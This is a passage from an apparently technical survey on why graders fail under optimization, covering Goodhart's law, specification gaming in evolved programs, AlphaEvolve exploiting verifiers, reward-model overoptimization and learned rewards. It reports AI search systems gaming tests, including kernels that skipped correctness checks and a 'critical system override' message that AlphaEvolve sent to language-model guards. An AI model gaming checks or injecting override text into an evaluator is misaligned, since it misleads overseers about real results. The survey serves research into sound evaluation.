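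Suppose the threshold is 5 points. If a candidate scores 52% in training and 50% on the holdout, the reported score is its training score, 52%. If it scores 70% in training and 52% on the holdout, the reported score is about 52%, which reveals the overfitting and uses one unit of the budget. When the budget runs out, the holdout can no longer be used and the researchers need new data. Candidates that do not overfit use almost none of the budget, so one holdout set can check far more of them than the budget has units.

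Both methods work best with thousands of examples. On a 60-task benchmark, one task is worth 1.7 points and the standard error is about 6.5 points, so a margin or threshold wide enough to screen out luck would also hide most of the real improvements a single rewrite produces. The budget also matters for systems that replace their graders during a search, because an anchor used repeatedly to decide which grader is better is itself a reused test set.

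## Exploiting the blind spots of a fixed grader

A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help when the grader measures the wrong thing, because every extra test has the same flaw. Even if the scores are perfectly repeatable and the scoring code can't be changed, a search will favor programs that exploit whatever the grader doesn't measure.

### Four types of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. The first two columns below follow the summaries in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020).

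| Type | Why the score and the goal separate | Would more tests of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score is an imperfect stand-in for the goal, so the top scorers are partly lucky | Yes, if the error is random |
| Extremal | The score tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at extremes | No, unless the tests reach the extremes |
| Causal | The score and the goal usually rise together, but raising the score does not raise the goal | No |
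| Adversarial | Whatever receives the score adapts to the test | No |

The regressional type includes the selection on noise covered in the previous section. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which a score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z and both follow a normal distribution. If the noise averages zero, the expected true quality of a candidate with a given score is

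average quality + (score − average quality) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When quality and noise vary equally, this gives the halved gain described in the previous section. Choosing the top scorer is still the best policy, because a higher score means higher expected quality. With the other three types, a higher score can mean a worse candidate.

*Embedded Agency* singles out the extremal type as hard to anticipate because behavior can change sharply outside the ordinary range. A researcher who checks the grader only on typical programs may find no problem.

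### Cases from digital evolution

Researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures have seen these failures for decades. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts from 90 submissions in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They chose accounts that were surprising, so the collection shows how scores fail but not how often.

**Swimmers that gained energy from rounding errors.** In 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks and scored them on how fast they swam in simulated water. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that was accurate enough for typical movements but accumulated errors during very fast ones. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and impossible speeds. Sims patched the simulator, and later creatures swam in physically realistic ways.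 This exploit is the extremal type, and testing in more pools would not have exposed it.

A later simulator for soft robots had a similar flaw. To save computation, it used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search, which rewarded movement, produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator pushed the cells back out, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

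GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code, and it scores each version by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. This fits the causal type best, because ordered output normally results from correct sorting, but GenProg produced it another way. In another project, which limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time. According to Lehman and colleagues, researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behavior.

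**Organisms that played dead.** Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds held steady for a while and then began to rise.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria then made the test inputs match the random inputs of the normal environment. This helped, but some organisms evolved to perform the speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Ofria finally stopped relying on the separate test and instead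 tracked copying speed along each family line in the normal environment, deleting any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

Selection made the organisms behave like an adversary that recognizes a test, even though they had no intentions. Measuring them in the environment that mattered fixed the problem.

Patching one flaw at a time doesn't always work. In another of these accounts, physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the algorithm placed every atom at the same point. After they corrected their energy model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

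### How AlphaEvolve exploited weak verifiers

Language-model searches find the same kinds of flaws. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of them and improved several. It also exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, a behavior they call the "cheating phenomenon".

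AlphaEvolve was first tried on the problem of finding a function that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to one unit. It could propose any function, and the scoring code estimated the overlap numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that received impossibly high scores. For example, suppose the code samples a function at 1,000 points and assumes that each value holds until the next point. It will count a very narrow spike at one of those points as a much wider block.

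Georgiev and colleagues say that next time they would accept only step functions with bounded heights and a fixed step width. A program can calculate the overlap of such functions exactly from a finite list of heights, so there is no estimation error to exploit. They had used this format on several related problems, and AlphaEvolve improved the earlier bounds on all of them.

A similar weakness arises when a condition must hold everywhere but the code checks it only at certain points. For example, a function that must never be negative can dip below zero between those points. On one such problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast verifier using ordinary rounded arithmetic with a slower one using exact fractions. For a related sphere-packing problem, they needed extended precision and exact fractions to define the verifier at all.

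Some blind spots come from the choice of tests. A problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for every n but scored it only when n was a perfect square. It found optimal tilings for all the perfect squares, but one of its programs performed inconsistently on other grids. Testing larger perfect squares would not have revealed the inconsistency. The program wasn't cheating in any useful sense, because it did what the score rewarded.

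Two experiments included a language model in the evaluator. In the first, AlphaEvolve's programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function. They could pay to see its value at a point or to question an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. Scoring one program took hundreds of oracle calls, so the researchers used a very cheap model. Some programs evolved to phrase their questions so that the oracle would mention the function. The researchers then restricted the oracle to "yes" or "no" and converted any other reply to "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model still got many hard questions wrong.

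The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three guards, each played by a cheap language model. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about a certain door. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would logically guarantee the $110 prize, but it won only $83 on average because the models misunderstood the questions. It tried simpler wording and then messages designed to override the models' instructions. The winning message, which announced a "critical system override" and told each guard to answer truthfully, earned $110 in all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

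The puzzle called for yes-or-no questions, but this narrow answer format was not enough because the programs could still write anything to the guards. A language-model grader that reads an agent's free text has the same weakness unless its designers also restrict or filter what the agent can send it.

### The speedups that skipped the calculation

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speedups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Outside users could not reproduce some of these speedups. The company said in a statement that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had in some cases avoided the correctness check (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"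 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana AI used, describes a common exploit of this kind, which games the evaluation rather than tampering with it. The kernel does nothing, but the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds the correct answer from an earlier calculation. The kernel therefore passes the check and runs very fast.

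In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana AI researchers (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later looked for other flaws in the benchmark. They ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speedups had reached 50 to 120 times. The lower average covers fewer tasks, so it does not show how much speedup the system could have achieved on the excluded tasks without exploiting their flaws.

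Some KernelBench tasks had such small outputs that a kernel returning only zeros could pass, because its error would be within the permitted limit. KernelBench also tested each kernel on a single input configuration, so a kernel could be written for that configuration and fail on others. Lange and colleagues built another benchmark, robust-kbench, that varies the starting values and input configurations and measures running time in several ways.

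*Kernel Contracts* (2026) treats the single-configuration problem as a missing requirement. The implied claim was that a kernel would work for every input shape it was supposed to support, but the benchmark only tested shapes on its list. Testing thousands of random inputs of the same shape would not have fixed this.

Other groups added separate checks for gaming. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write kernels, found that it sometimes copied the reference implementation instead, and added strict rules against this. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviewed Sakana AI's published kernels for 59 problems, starting with the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem and moving to the next fastest if that one gamed the test. This was possible because the archive had kept the slower kernels.

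### Hidden weaknesses in evolved systems software

The kernel exploits were easy to suspect because the speedups were so large. But an evolved program can also do well on the benchmark legitimately and still have serious faults elsewhere. *AIChilles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to find such faults in programs that manage computer systems, for example by scheduling database transactions. The tool searches for valid inputs on which the evolved program does worse than the original human-written program.

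They tested 30 evolved programs, covering five applications, three evolutionary search systems and two language models. For each combination, they took the program with the highest score. The tool found 49 distinct weaknesses, counting inputs that triggered the same faulty function as one:

- 25 cases of much longer running time
- 11 cases of much higher memory use
- 7 crashes or invalid results
- 6 cases of worse solutions

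Many of the faults appear only on larger or unusual inputs. One application assigns language models to graphics chips so that no chip is overloaded. The original program checks each chip once per model, so ten times as many chips means ten times as much work. One evolved version also compares every chip with all the others, which raises that to a hundred times as much work. Another evolved program, which copies heavily used parts of a model across chips, fills 20 places at a time from a list of the busiest parts. It crashed on a valid input with only 8 parts because it tried to read past the end of the list.

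Zhou and colleagues tried to prevent these weaknesses in one search system, AdaEvolve, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Adding warnings to the prompt did not work. They then ran their tool on every candidate, deducted 100 points if it found a weakness, and gave the failing input to the language model. The tool found no weaknesses in the final programs, but their gains over the human-written programs changed considerably. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

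| Application | Gain from ordinary evolution | Gain with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Database transactions | 49.8% | 3.9% |
| Assigning models to chips | 19.9% | 0% |
| Balancing parts of a model | 11.9% | 21.4% |
| Reordering data for language models | 5.5% | 2.9% |

On a fifth application, data transfer between clouds, neither version improved on the human program.

Most of the original gains may still be real despite the drop. The penalty applies if a candidate does worse than the human program on even one valid input that the tool finds, and many useful programs are better on average but worse in some cases. A 100-point penalty also gives no credit for a large improvement that comes with a small regression. The rise from 11.9% to 21.4% shows that looking for failures can even help the search, though this result comes from one application.

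The result is also limited because Zhou and colleagues used the same tool to guide the search and to check the final programs. This made the tool part of the evaluator, so programs could evolve to avoid the failures it detects while keeping others. Checking the final programs with a different tool would give better evidence that they had become more robust.

### When the grader is a learned model

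A learned grader has blind spots that nobody wrote into it. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements using reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the gold model, then selected answers by proxy score and checked how the gold model rated them.

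One way of selecting was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves the chosen answers away from the language model's usual ones, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of this divergence, the average gold score followed a simple curve:

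true reward = d(a − bd).

The reward is measured relative to the language model's usual answers, so it starts at zero. The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it peaks at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10.

Because d grows very slowly with n, reaching that peak would take about 200 billion samples. The experiments stopped at 60,000, where d is about 3.2. The table shows how much the peak depends on b.

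| Samples (n) | d | True reward if b = 0.1 | True reward if b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

With b = 0.25, the reward peaks at about 150 samples. Selecting from more samples makes the chosen answers worse, even though their proxy scores keep rising.

Gao and colleagues attribute the falling part of the curve mainly to the extremal type of Goodhart's law, in which strong selection favors answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so selection could go further before it did harm. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

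The team fitted the curve to results for up to 1,000 samples and correctly predicted results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence for its shape in this setting. But the gold model was itself a reward model, so the experiment leaves out any difference between its preferences and what people want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curve may not hold for models that can.

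The curve is only a rough guide to agent search. Choosing the best of 80 independent candidates gives d = 1.8, but in an archive search each new agent builds on earlier selected ones, so the population can move much further from where it started. The team found a different curve, d(a − b ln d), for reinforcement learning, which also builds on earlier steps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that how badly a grader fails depends on how often it makes very large errors. If these errors are rare enough, an extreme score is still likely to reflect some real quality, but if they are more common, it is more likely to reflect an extreme error. Further optimization then becomes useless for the true goal (weak Goodhart) or harmful to it (strong Goodhart). The sorting test made an extreme error of this kind when it gave full marks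 to a program that did nothing.

Two common safeguards have limits. The first penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the KL divergence. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this had the same effect as stopping early and did not increase the true reward attainable at a given distance. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites a later result that such a penalty does not solve the problem when very large errors are common. The second safeguard combines several reward models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work finding that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. Models trained on similar data can share a blind spot, which averaging their scores will not remove.

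### When fixed graders hold up

Exact verification offers the strongest protection, and it allows the search itself to use an approximate score. AlphaEvolve searched for ways to arrange spheres around a central sphere in 11 dimensions, using approximate arithmetic to measure how much the spheres overlapped. Once the overlap was tiny, a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement existed nearby. This raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593.

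Narrow output formats help because they leave fewer ways to produce an unexpected input, but they can also exclude good solutions. In a problem about points and lines, Georgiev and colleagues allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts, so that the computer could check exactly whether a point lay on a line. Some arrangements do not fit this format, so the search could never find them.

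Limiting the search also helps, especially with a learned grader, when the true reward rises and then falls as the search continues. Researchers can't locate the peak from the grader's own scores, so they need occasional checks against something more trustworthy, such as human judgments. A short search protects poorly against exploits that are easy to find. In a single attempt, a language model can write a kernel that does nothing, and it will outscore every kernel that does the required computation.

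### Formal checkers and wrong specifications

A formal proof checker such as Lean verifies that every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. In one AlphaEvolve project, the search found a geometric construction, a second AI system wrote a proof about its size, and a third translated the proof into Lean. Such a checker removes the errors that come from testing only some cases, because it accepts a claim about all whole numbers only if the proof covers all of them. A method that works only for perfect squares would not pass.

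The checker does not test whether the claim is the one people wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires its output to be in order for every input. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and someone could prove it in Lean. A better specification also requires the output to contain exactly the same items as the input. This excludes that program but still allows one that takes a year to sort a thousand numbers, unless the specification also limits running time.

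This problem also occurs in practice. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, evolution designed a lens system that met the formal specifications and was twice as good as earlier designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick. Nobody had thought to set a maximum thickness, so a proof that the design met the specifications would still have been correct.

Formal checking still reduces the problem. A person can read a one-page specification more easily than thousands of lines of evolved code, and can correct it before the search begins. Formal checking works best when experts already agree on a precise statement, as they do for many mathematical problems. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve with exact checks, people still have to design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". For tasks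 such as reviewing a research paper, nobody has a complete specification to give the checker.

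## Learned rewards under a fixed outer objective

In the searches described so far, one score both defines success and guides every change. Meta-learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn learning methods, separates these two roles. A learner trains on an inner objective, which the search can change. A fixed outer measure then scores the trained learner, and the search keeps the inner objectives that produced high-scoring learners.

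Most of this work uses reinforcement learning. An agent receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward. Its total reward over an episode is called the return. In this design, the outer measure is the evaluator, and the inner reward is part of what it evaluates. The inner reward is like a study plan, which students can change freely, and the outer measure is like an exam, where a bad plan shows up in the result.

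### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto set out this idea in 2009, with biological evolution as the model. Evolution selects animals for reproducing, but an animal learns from hunger, pain and pleasure. Their optimal reward problem is to find the reward function r whose learner has the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax E[F(h)], taken over the allowed reward functions r.

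Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r in an environment drawn from a fixed distribution, and F is the fixed fitness function. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), F is the total task reward over the agent's lifetime, so mistakes the agent makes while learning lower F.

F itself is often not the best reward, even though it is the obvious choice. Suppose a simulated animal lives for 1,000 steps and has to drink before each meal. Its fitness is the number of meals it eats. Once it has learned the routine, it eats every 10 steps.

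| Inner reward | Steps needed to learn the routine | Meals in a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per meal | 600 | 40 |
| 1 per meal and 0.1 per drink | 300 | 70 |
| 1 per meal and 5 per drink | Never learns it; stays at the water | 0 |

If the animal is rewarded only for meals, it learns nothing until it happens to find water and then food. A small reward for drinking teaches it the first half of the routine sooner. This helps because the animal is a limited learner. If it knew the best plan from birth, no reward could improve on the fitness measure.

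The large reward for drinking is a bad inner objective, and the search discards it because fitness counts only meals. If the animal could pick its own reward and the search ranked animals by the reward they collected, an animal with the third row's reward would win, and it would resemble the hedonistic chess agent that replaced its scoring function.

Singh and colleagues used one such task, the hungry-thirsty task. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the best reward captured both regularities shared by all the environments and particular features of how the agent interacted with them. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) explains that Singh and colleagues found this reward by trying every combination of reward parameters, and it could differ from the reward that the fitness function would suggest. Exhaustive search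 is practical only with a few parameters, so later researchers turned to evolution and gradient methods.

### From a learned loss to a learned algorithm

Three later systems search over more than the reward. Evolved Policy Gradients (EPG) learns the loss function, the quantity the agent is trained to minimize. The Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and DiscoRL learn the whole rule for updating the agent from experience.

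| | EPG | LPG | DiscoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to change | Loss function | Update rule, including what the agent predicts | The same, at much larger scale |
| Fixed outer measure | Return after training | Return at the end of training | Agents' performance in their environments |
| Tasks used to learn it | One family of simulated robot tasks | 15 toy environments | 57 Atari games, later 103 environments |
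| Furthest new tasks | Targets in the opposite direction | Atari games | Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban |

**EPG.** *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), by a team from OpenAI, UC Berkeley and MIT, represents the loss as a small neural network that reads the agent's recent experience. Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Make 64 versions of the current loss by adding random noise to its parameters.
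2. Use each version to train four new agents from scratch, each on a random variant of the task.
3. Measure the return of the trained agents.
4. Shift the loss's parameters toward the versions whose agents did best.

The search ran for 5,000 rounds. For the first 500, the team mixed in a hand-designed loss and gradually removed it, because an agent learns almost nothing from a random loss.

On several tasks, agents trained with a finished loss that did not use the reward still learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with PPO, a standard hand-designed algorithm. The loss had evidently encoded the goal during the search, though the comparison somewhat favored EPG because PPO works poorly with the small batches of experience used here. A loss that doesn't need the reward is useful when nobody can measure the reward outside a simulator, but it would keep training the agent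 toward the old goal if the goal changed in a way the agent couldn't observe. On tasks where the correct direction varied and the agent couldn't see it, the loss needed the reward as an input.

EPG's best transfer result came from a simulated four-legged "ant". EPG learned the loss using only targets to the ant's right, but the loss also trained new ants to reach targets to their left. Two rival methods that learned policies directly sent the ant the wrong way in this test, although one recovered slowly with further training. A loss learned for one family of tasks was still unlikely to help with a very different one, such as the video game Space Invaders.

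**LPG.** Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, aimed for a rule that would work in any environment. At each step, a neural network with parameters η reads the reward, the probability the agent gave to its chosen action, the agent's predictions and a few other signals. It then outputs how strongly to encourage or discourage the action and what the agent should have predicted. It never reads the observations or learns which action the agent took, so the same network can train agents in a grid world or a video game. The outer objective is

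η* = argmax E[G],

where G is the agent's expected return at the end of its training, averaged over environments and starting agents.

The agent makes 30 predictions with no assigned meaning, and their use is determined by the search. They came to encode expected future reward, known as a value function. A version with a hand-designed value function did much worse on the training environments. Giving the inner rule more freedom therefore improved performance under the same outer measure.

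LPG beat A2C, a hand-designed algorithm, on most of LPG's 15 training environments. On Atari, which was not used in training, its agents exceeded human scores in 14 games but scored lower than A2C overall. Atari performance rose with the number of toy environments used in the search. It improved especially when these included simple chains in which the first action determines a reward much later.

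**DiscoRL.** Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*) scaled up the approach. Hundreds of agents learned in parallel, each in its own environment, using one shared network as their learning rule. The search adjusted this network to improve the agents' performance. It first ran on 57 Atari games and produced Disco57, a rule that transferred to two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Adding those collections to the search produced Disco103. The team then tested both rules on three further games with very different observations and actions. Across their benchmarks, the rules matched or beat the best hand-designed algorithms. The search produced better rules when the training environments were more numerous, more varied and harder.

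*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) independently tests Disco103 under much less favorable conditions. The agents were small networks that read the game's memory instead of its images and trained for far less time than in DiscoRL's own Atari tests. Disco103 had a higher average score than DQN, a classic hand-designed algorithm, on two of six tasks. In Breakout it averaged 1.6 points, about the same as an untrained rule, while DQN averaged 9.2. Breakout is one of the standard 57 Atari games, so the problem was probably the unfamiliar agent or the short training rather than an unfamiliar game.

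Language models can also write the learning rule. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which candidates may change the loss and other learning logic. The policy network and the optimizer stay fixed, so a higher score can't come from a bigger network.

### Reward functions for a walking robot

The DGM-H runs on paper review also included a robot task, which adds a level to this design. A hyperagent reads a description of what a four-legged robot should do and writes a reward function in Python. PPO uses this function to train the robot in a simulator, and a fixed measure scores the robot's behavior. The search can change the hyperagent, and the hyperagent can write any reward function, but neither can change the measure.

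During the search, the task was to walk forward at a commanded speed, measured by the squared difference between the commanded and actual velocities. Each hyperagent wrote three reward functions and, if any of them worked, three more. Its score was the average result. In its notes, the best hyperagent recommended rewarding level posture as well as speed tracking, and penalizing jerky movements, although the measure covered only speed.

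For the final test, hyperagents had to write a reward function for a goal they had not practiced, raising the robot's torso as high as possible. Rewarding height directly, the natural choice, trains the robot to stand as tall as it can and stay there. Jumping would take its torso higher, but the robot has to crouch first, which lowers its reward. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

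| Source of the reward function | Height score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DGM-H | 0.372 | 0.355–0.436 |
| DGM customized by hand | 0.348 | 0.305–0.385 |
| Height itself as the reward | 0.348 | – |
| DGM-H with the initial meta agent doing all the rewriting | 0.213 | 0.180–0.348 |
| DGM-H without an archive | 0.116 | 0.0–0.348 |
| Initial agent | 0.060 | – |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0–0.090 |

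DGM-H almost always wrote reward functions that taught the robot to jump, while the hand-customized DGM often wrote ones that taught it only to stand. In this case the best inner reward differs from the evaluation measure, and the fixed walking score was enough to produce agents that could find that reward.

The improvement in reward design is smaller than the rise from 0.060 to 0.372 suggests. The initial agent's reward functions typically either failed to compile, for example because they referred to variables that the simulator didn't have, or did not train the robot effectively. Any agent that simply returned working code to reward height would have scored 0.348, so the gain from better design was about 0.024, or 7%. DGM-H's lead over the hand-customized DGM was also not statistically significant. The experiment covers only one training task and one test task, both on the same robot.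 (A later section covers an obstacle curriculum for this robot.)

### Why the outer measure has to be sound

Only the outer measure corrects a bad inner objective, so changing the inner objective is safe only as far as the outer measure is sound. A better inner reward raises the outer score even where that measure is wrong. Jumping was the right answer because the score depended on height. If someone had wanted the robot to hold a camera steady as high as possible, jumping would still have scored best, even though rewarding height directly would have produced a more useful robot.

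The extra level can also make a mistake harder to find. Zhang and colleagues could read the reward functions their agents wrote, but DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, so researchers have to infer what it encourages from the behavior of the agents it trains.

### Measures that stop too early

Judging a learning rule takes a lot of computation because it requires training an agent with the rule first. DiscoRL used 2,048 specialized processor cores for 60 hours to discover Disco103, according to Gaspard. Judging each rule after a short period of training saves computation but favors rules that look good early, a problem Wu and colleagues (2018) called short-horizon bias.

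Suppose a model's error starts at 100 points, of which 80 reflect what it has yet to learn and 20 are jitter from large updates. Each large update removes 1% of what remains to be learned. Each small update removes only 0.1%, but the jitter falls to 2 points as soon as small updates begin. One rule switches to small updates at the start, and the other switches after 500 large ones.

| Updates so far | Error if the rule switches at once | Error if the rule waits |
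|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.2 | 92.4 |
| 100 | 74.4 | 49.3 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 2.3 |

A search that measures error after 10 updates would choose the rule that switches at once, which ends up with more than ten times the error. Repeating the test would not help, because the short measurement is accurate but doesn't measure the final error.

LPG is exposed to this bias even though its stated objective is the return at the end of training. To improve its rule, the search has to trace the effect of each change through the agent's updates, which are too numerous to store in memory. Oh and colleagues therefore traced the effect through a limited number of updates at a time. They did not measure how much this changed the resulting rule.

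EPG avoids the shortcut by training every agent for the full period and counting only its final return. When the team also evolved the agents' starting policies, returns were often lower at first but higher by the end, as one would expect from a search that doesn't penalize early exploration. But a loss evolved on a hopping robot with training runs of 128 updates worked well only up to that point. When the team continued to 1,536 updates, performance declined and then collapsed, because the search had never tested the loss for that long. The team fixed this by starting each training run from a policy chosen at random from those that earlier runs had produced.

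*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) shows that how Disco103 ranks against another algorithm can depend on the length of the test. Luo and Li trained agents to navigate alongside a teammate, and compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. MAPPO had the higher team score after about 131,000 training steps, but Disco103 was ahead after eight times as many. A search that compared the two after the shorter period would have discarded Disco103.

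Archive searches face a related problem when they score an agent before it has descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade scores in effect lengthen the test by counting the results of an agent's descendants.

### Measures that cover too few tasks

The outer measure is an average over a set of training tasks, so a rule can score well by exploiting what those tasks have in common. Gaspard tested whether automatically generated games could replace human-designed ones in DiscoRL's procedure. In each game, a random neural network determines how the situation changes after an action. The reward depends partly on a second random network's rating of the new situation and partly on whether the action matches a third network's choice. Every game lasts exactly 128 steps and gives a reward at each step.

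He learned a rule from 16 such games and compared it with DQN and with the same rule before training. The untrained rule did no better than random play on the generated games.

| Test | Share of the gap to DQN that the learned rule closed |
|---|---|
| The 16 games used in the search | 88–98%, depending on the group of games |
| Four new generated games | 96% |
| Six human-designed games and control tasks | 19–65%, depending on the task |

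The last row measures the gap from the untrained rule, calculated from the published scores, and the others measure it from random play. The learned rule did about as well on new games of the same kind as on its training games, so a test on held-out games from the same generator would have shown almost no problem. The weakness appeared only on tasks from other sources. One was Acrobot, in which an agent must swing a jointed arm back and forth to build momentum before it can reach the goal. Agents trained with the rule almost always failed at it after 500,000 steps, although four of five succeeded after 4 million.

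Gaspard ran the search only once and with far less computation than DiscoRL, so the poor transfer may also reflect too little training. But EPG, LPG and DiscoRL show the same pattern on a larger scale. EPG's loss worked within one family of tasks, while LPG and DiscoRL transferred more widely as researchers added training environments. Oh and colleagues warn that a learned rule may pick up unintended biases from its training environments.

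### Measures that credit the wrong learner

An outer measure can also mislead when the score depends on something else that is learning. In the shorter navigation runs by Luo and Li, the team with the Disco103 agent raised its score by 1.07 points. But when they paired the trained agent with its teammate as it had been before training, the pair scored 0.12 points lower than the two untrained agents had. The team had improved because the teammate improved and the two had adapted to each other.

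If a search for learning rules used the team score as its outer measure, a rule would get credit for progress made by the agent's teammate. Luo and Li therefore also tested each agent with ten fixed partners it had never trained with, both before and after its training. Because these partners did not change, any improvement in the score had to come from the agent.

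## What evolutionary computation learned from co-evolving tests

Luo and Li used fixed partners to deal with a problem that evolutionary computation had faced decades earlier. When two populations learn against each other, a score shows only how they compare at that moment. Researchers accepted this because tests that evolve can stay difficult. With fixed tests, once most programs in a population pass most of them, the scores barely differ and provide little basis for selection.

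### Sorting networks and their parasites

In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) looked for short sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons, each of which swaps the items in two given positions if they are in the wrong order. The aim is to find the shortest list that sorts every possible input. For 16 items, mathematicians had reduced the record from 65 comparisons in 1962 to 60 in 1969.

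Hillis first evolved only the networks. He placed 65,536 of them on a grid, scored each on a random sample of inputs, and let the better half reproduce with nearby partners for up to 5,000 generations. Each network had 60 to 120 comparisons, and all of them began with the same 32 comparisons as most of the best known networks. The search settled on a few reasonable designs that it could improve only by first making them worse. Most of the testing was also wasted, because after a few generations nearly all the networks could sort nearly all the random inputs.

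He then added a second population to the grid. Each of its members was a set of 10 to 20 test inputs. In every generation:

1. Each network tries to sort the inputs in the test set at its own grid position.
2. The network's score depends on how many it sorts, and the test set's score is the number that the network gets wrong.
3. The high scorers in each population reproduce, with mutation and recombination.

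Hillis called the networks hosts and the test sets parasites, and later researchers kept the terms.

| Source of the network | Comparisons needed for 16 items |
|---|---|
| Best known in 1962 | 65 |
| Best known in 1964 | 63 |
| Best known in 1990 (found in 1969) | 60 |
| Evolution with random tests | 65 |
| Evolution with evolving tests | 61 |

Whenever a flawed design became common, test sets that exposed the flaw scored well and multiplied, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with random tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests were still changing after tens of thousands. Each generation also took less computation, because a few hard inputs replaced a large sample of mostly easy ones.

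Hillis reported the best network of each kind but no averages over repeated runs, so it is unclear how reliably evolving the tests helped. Casas (2015) criticizes this lack of measurement in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*.

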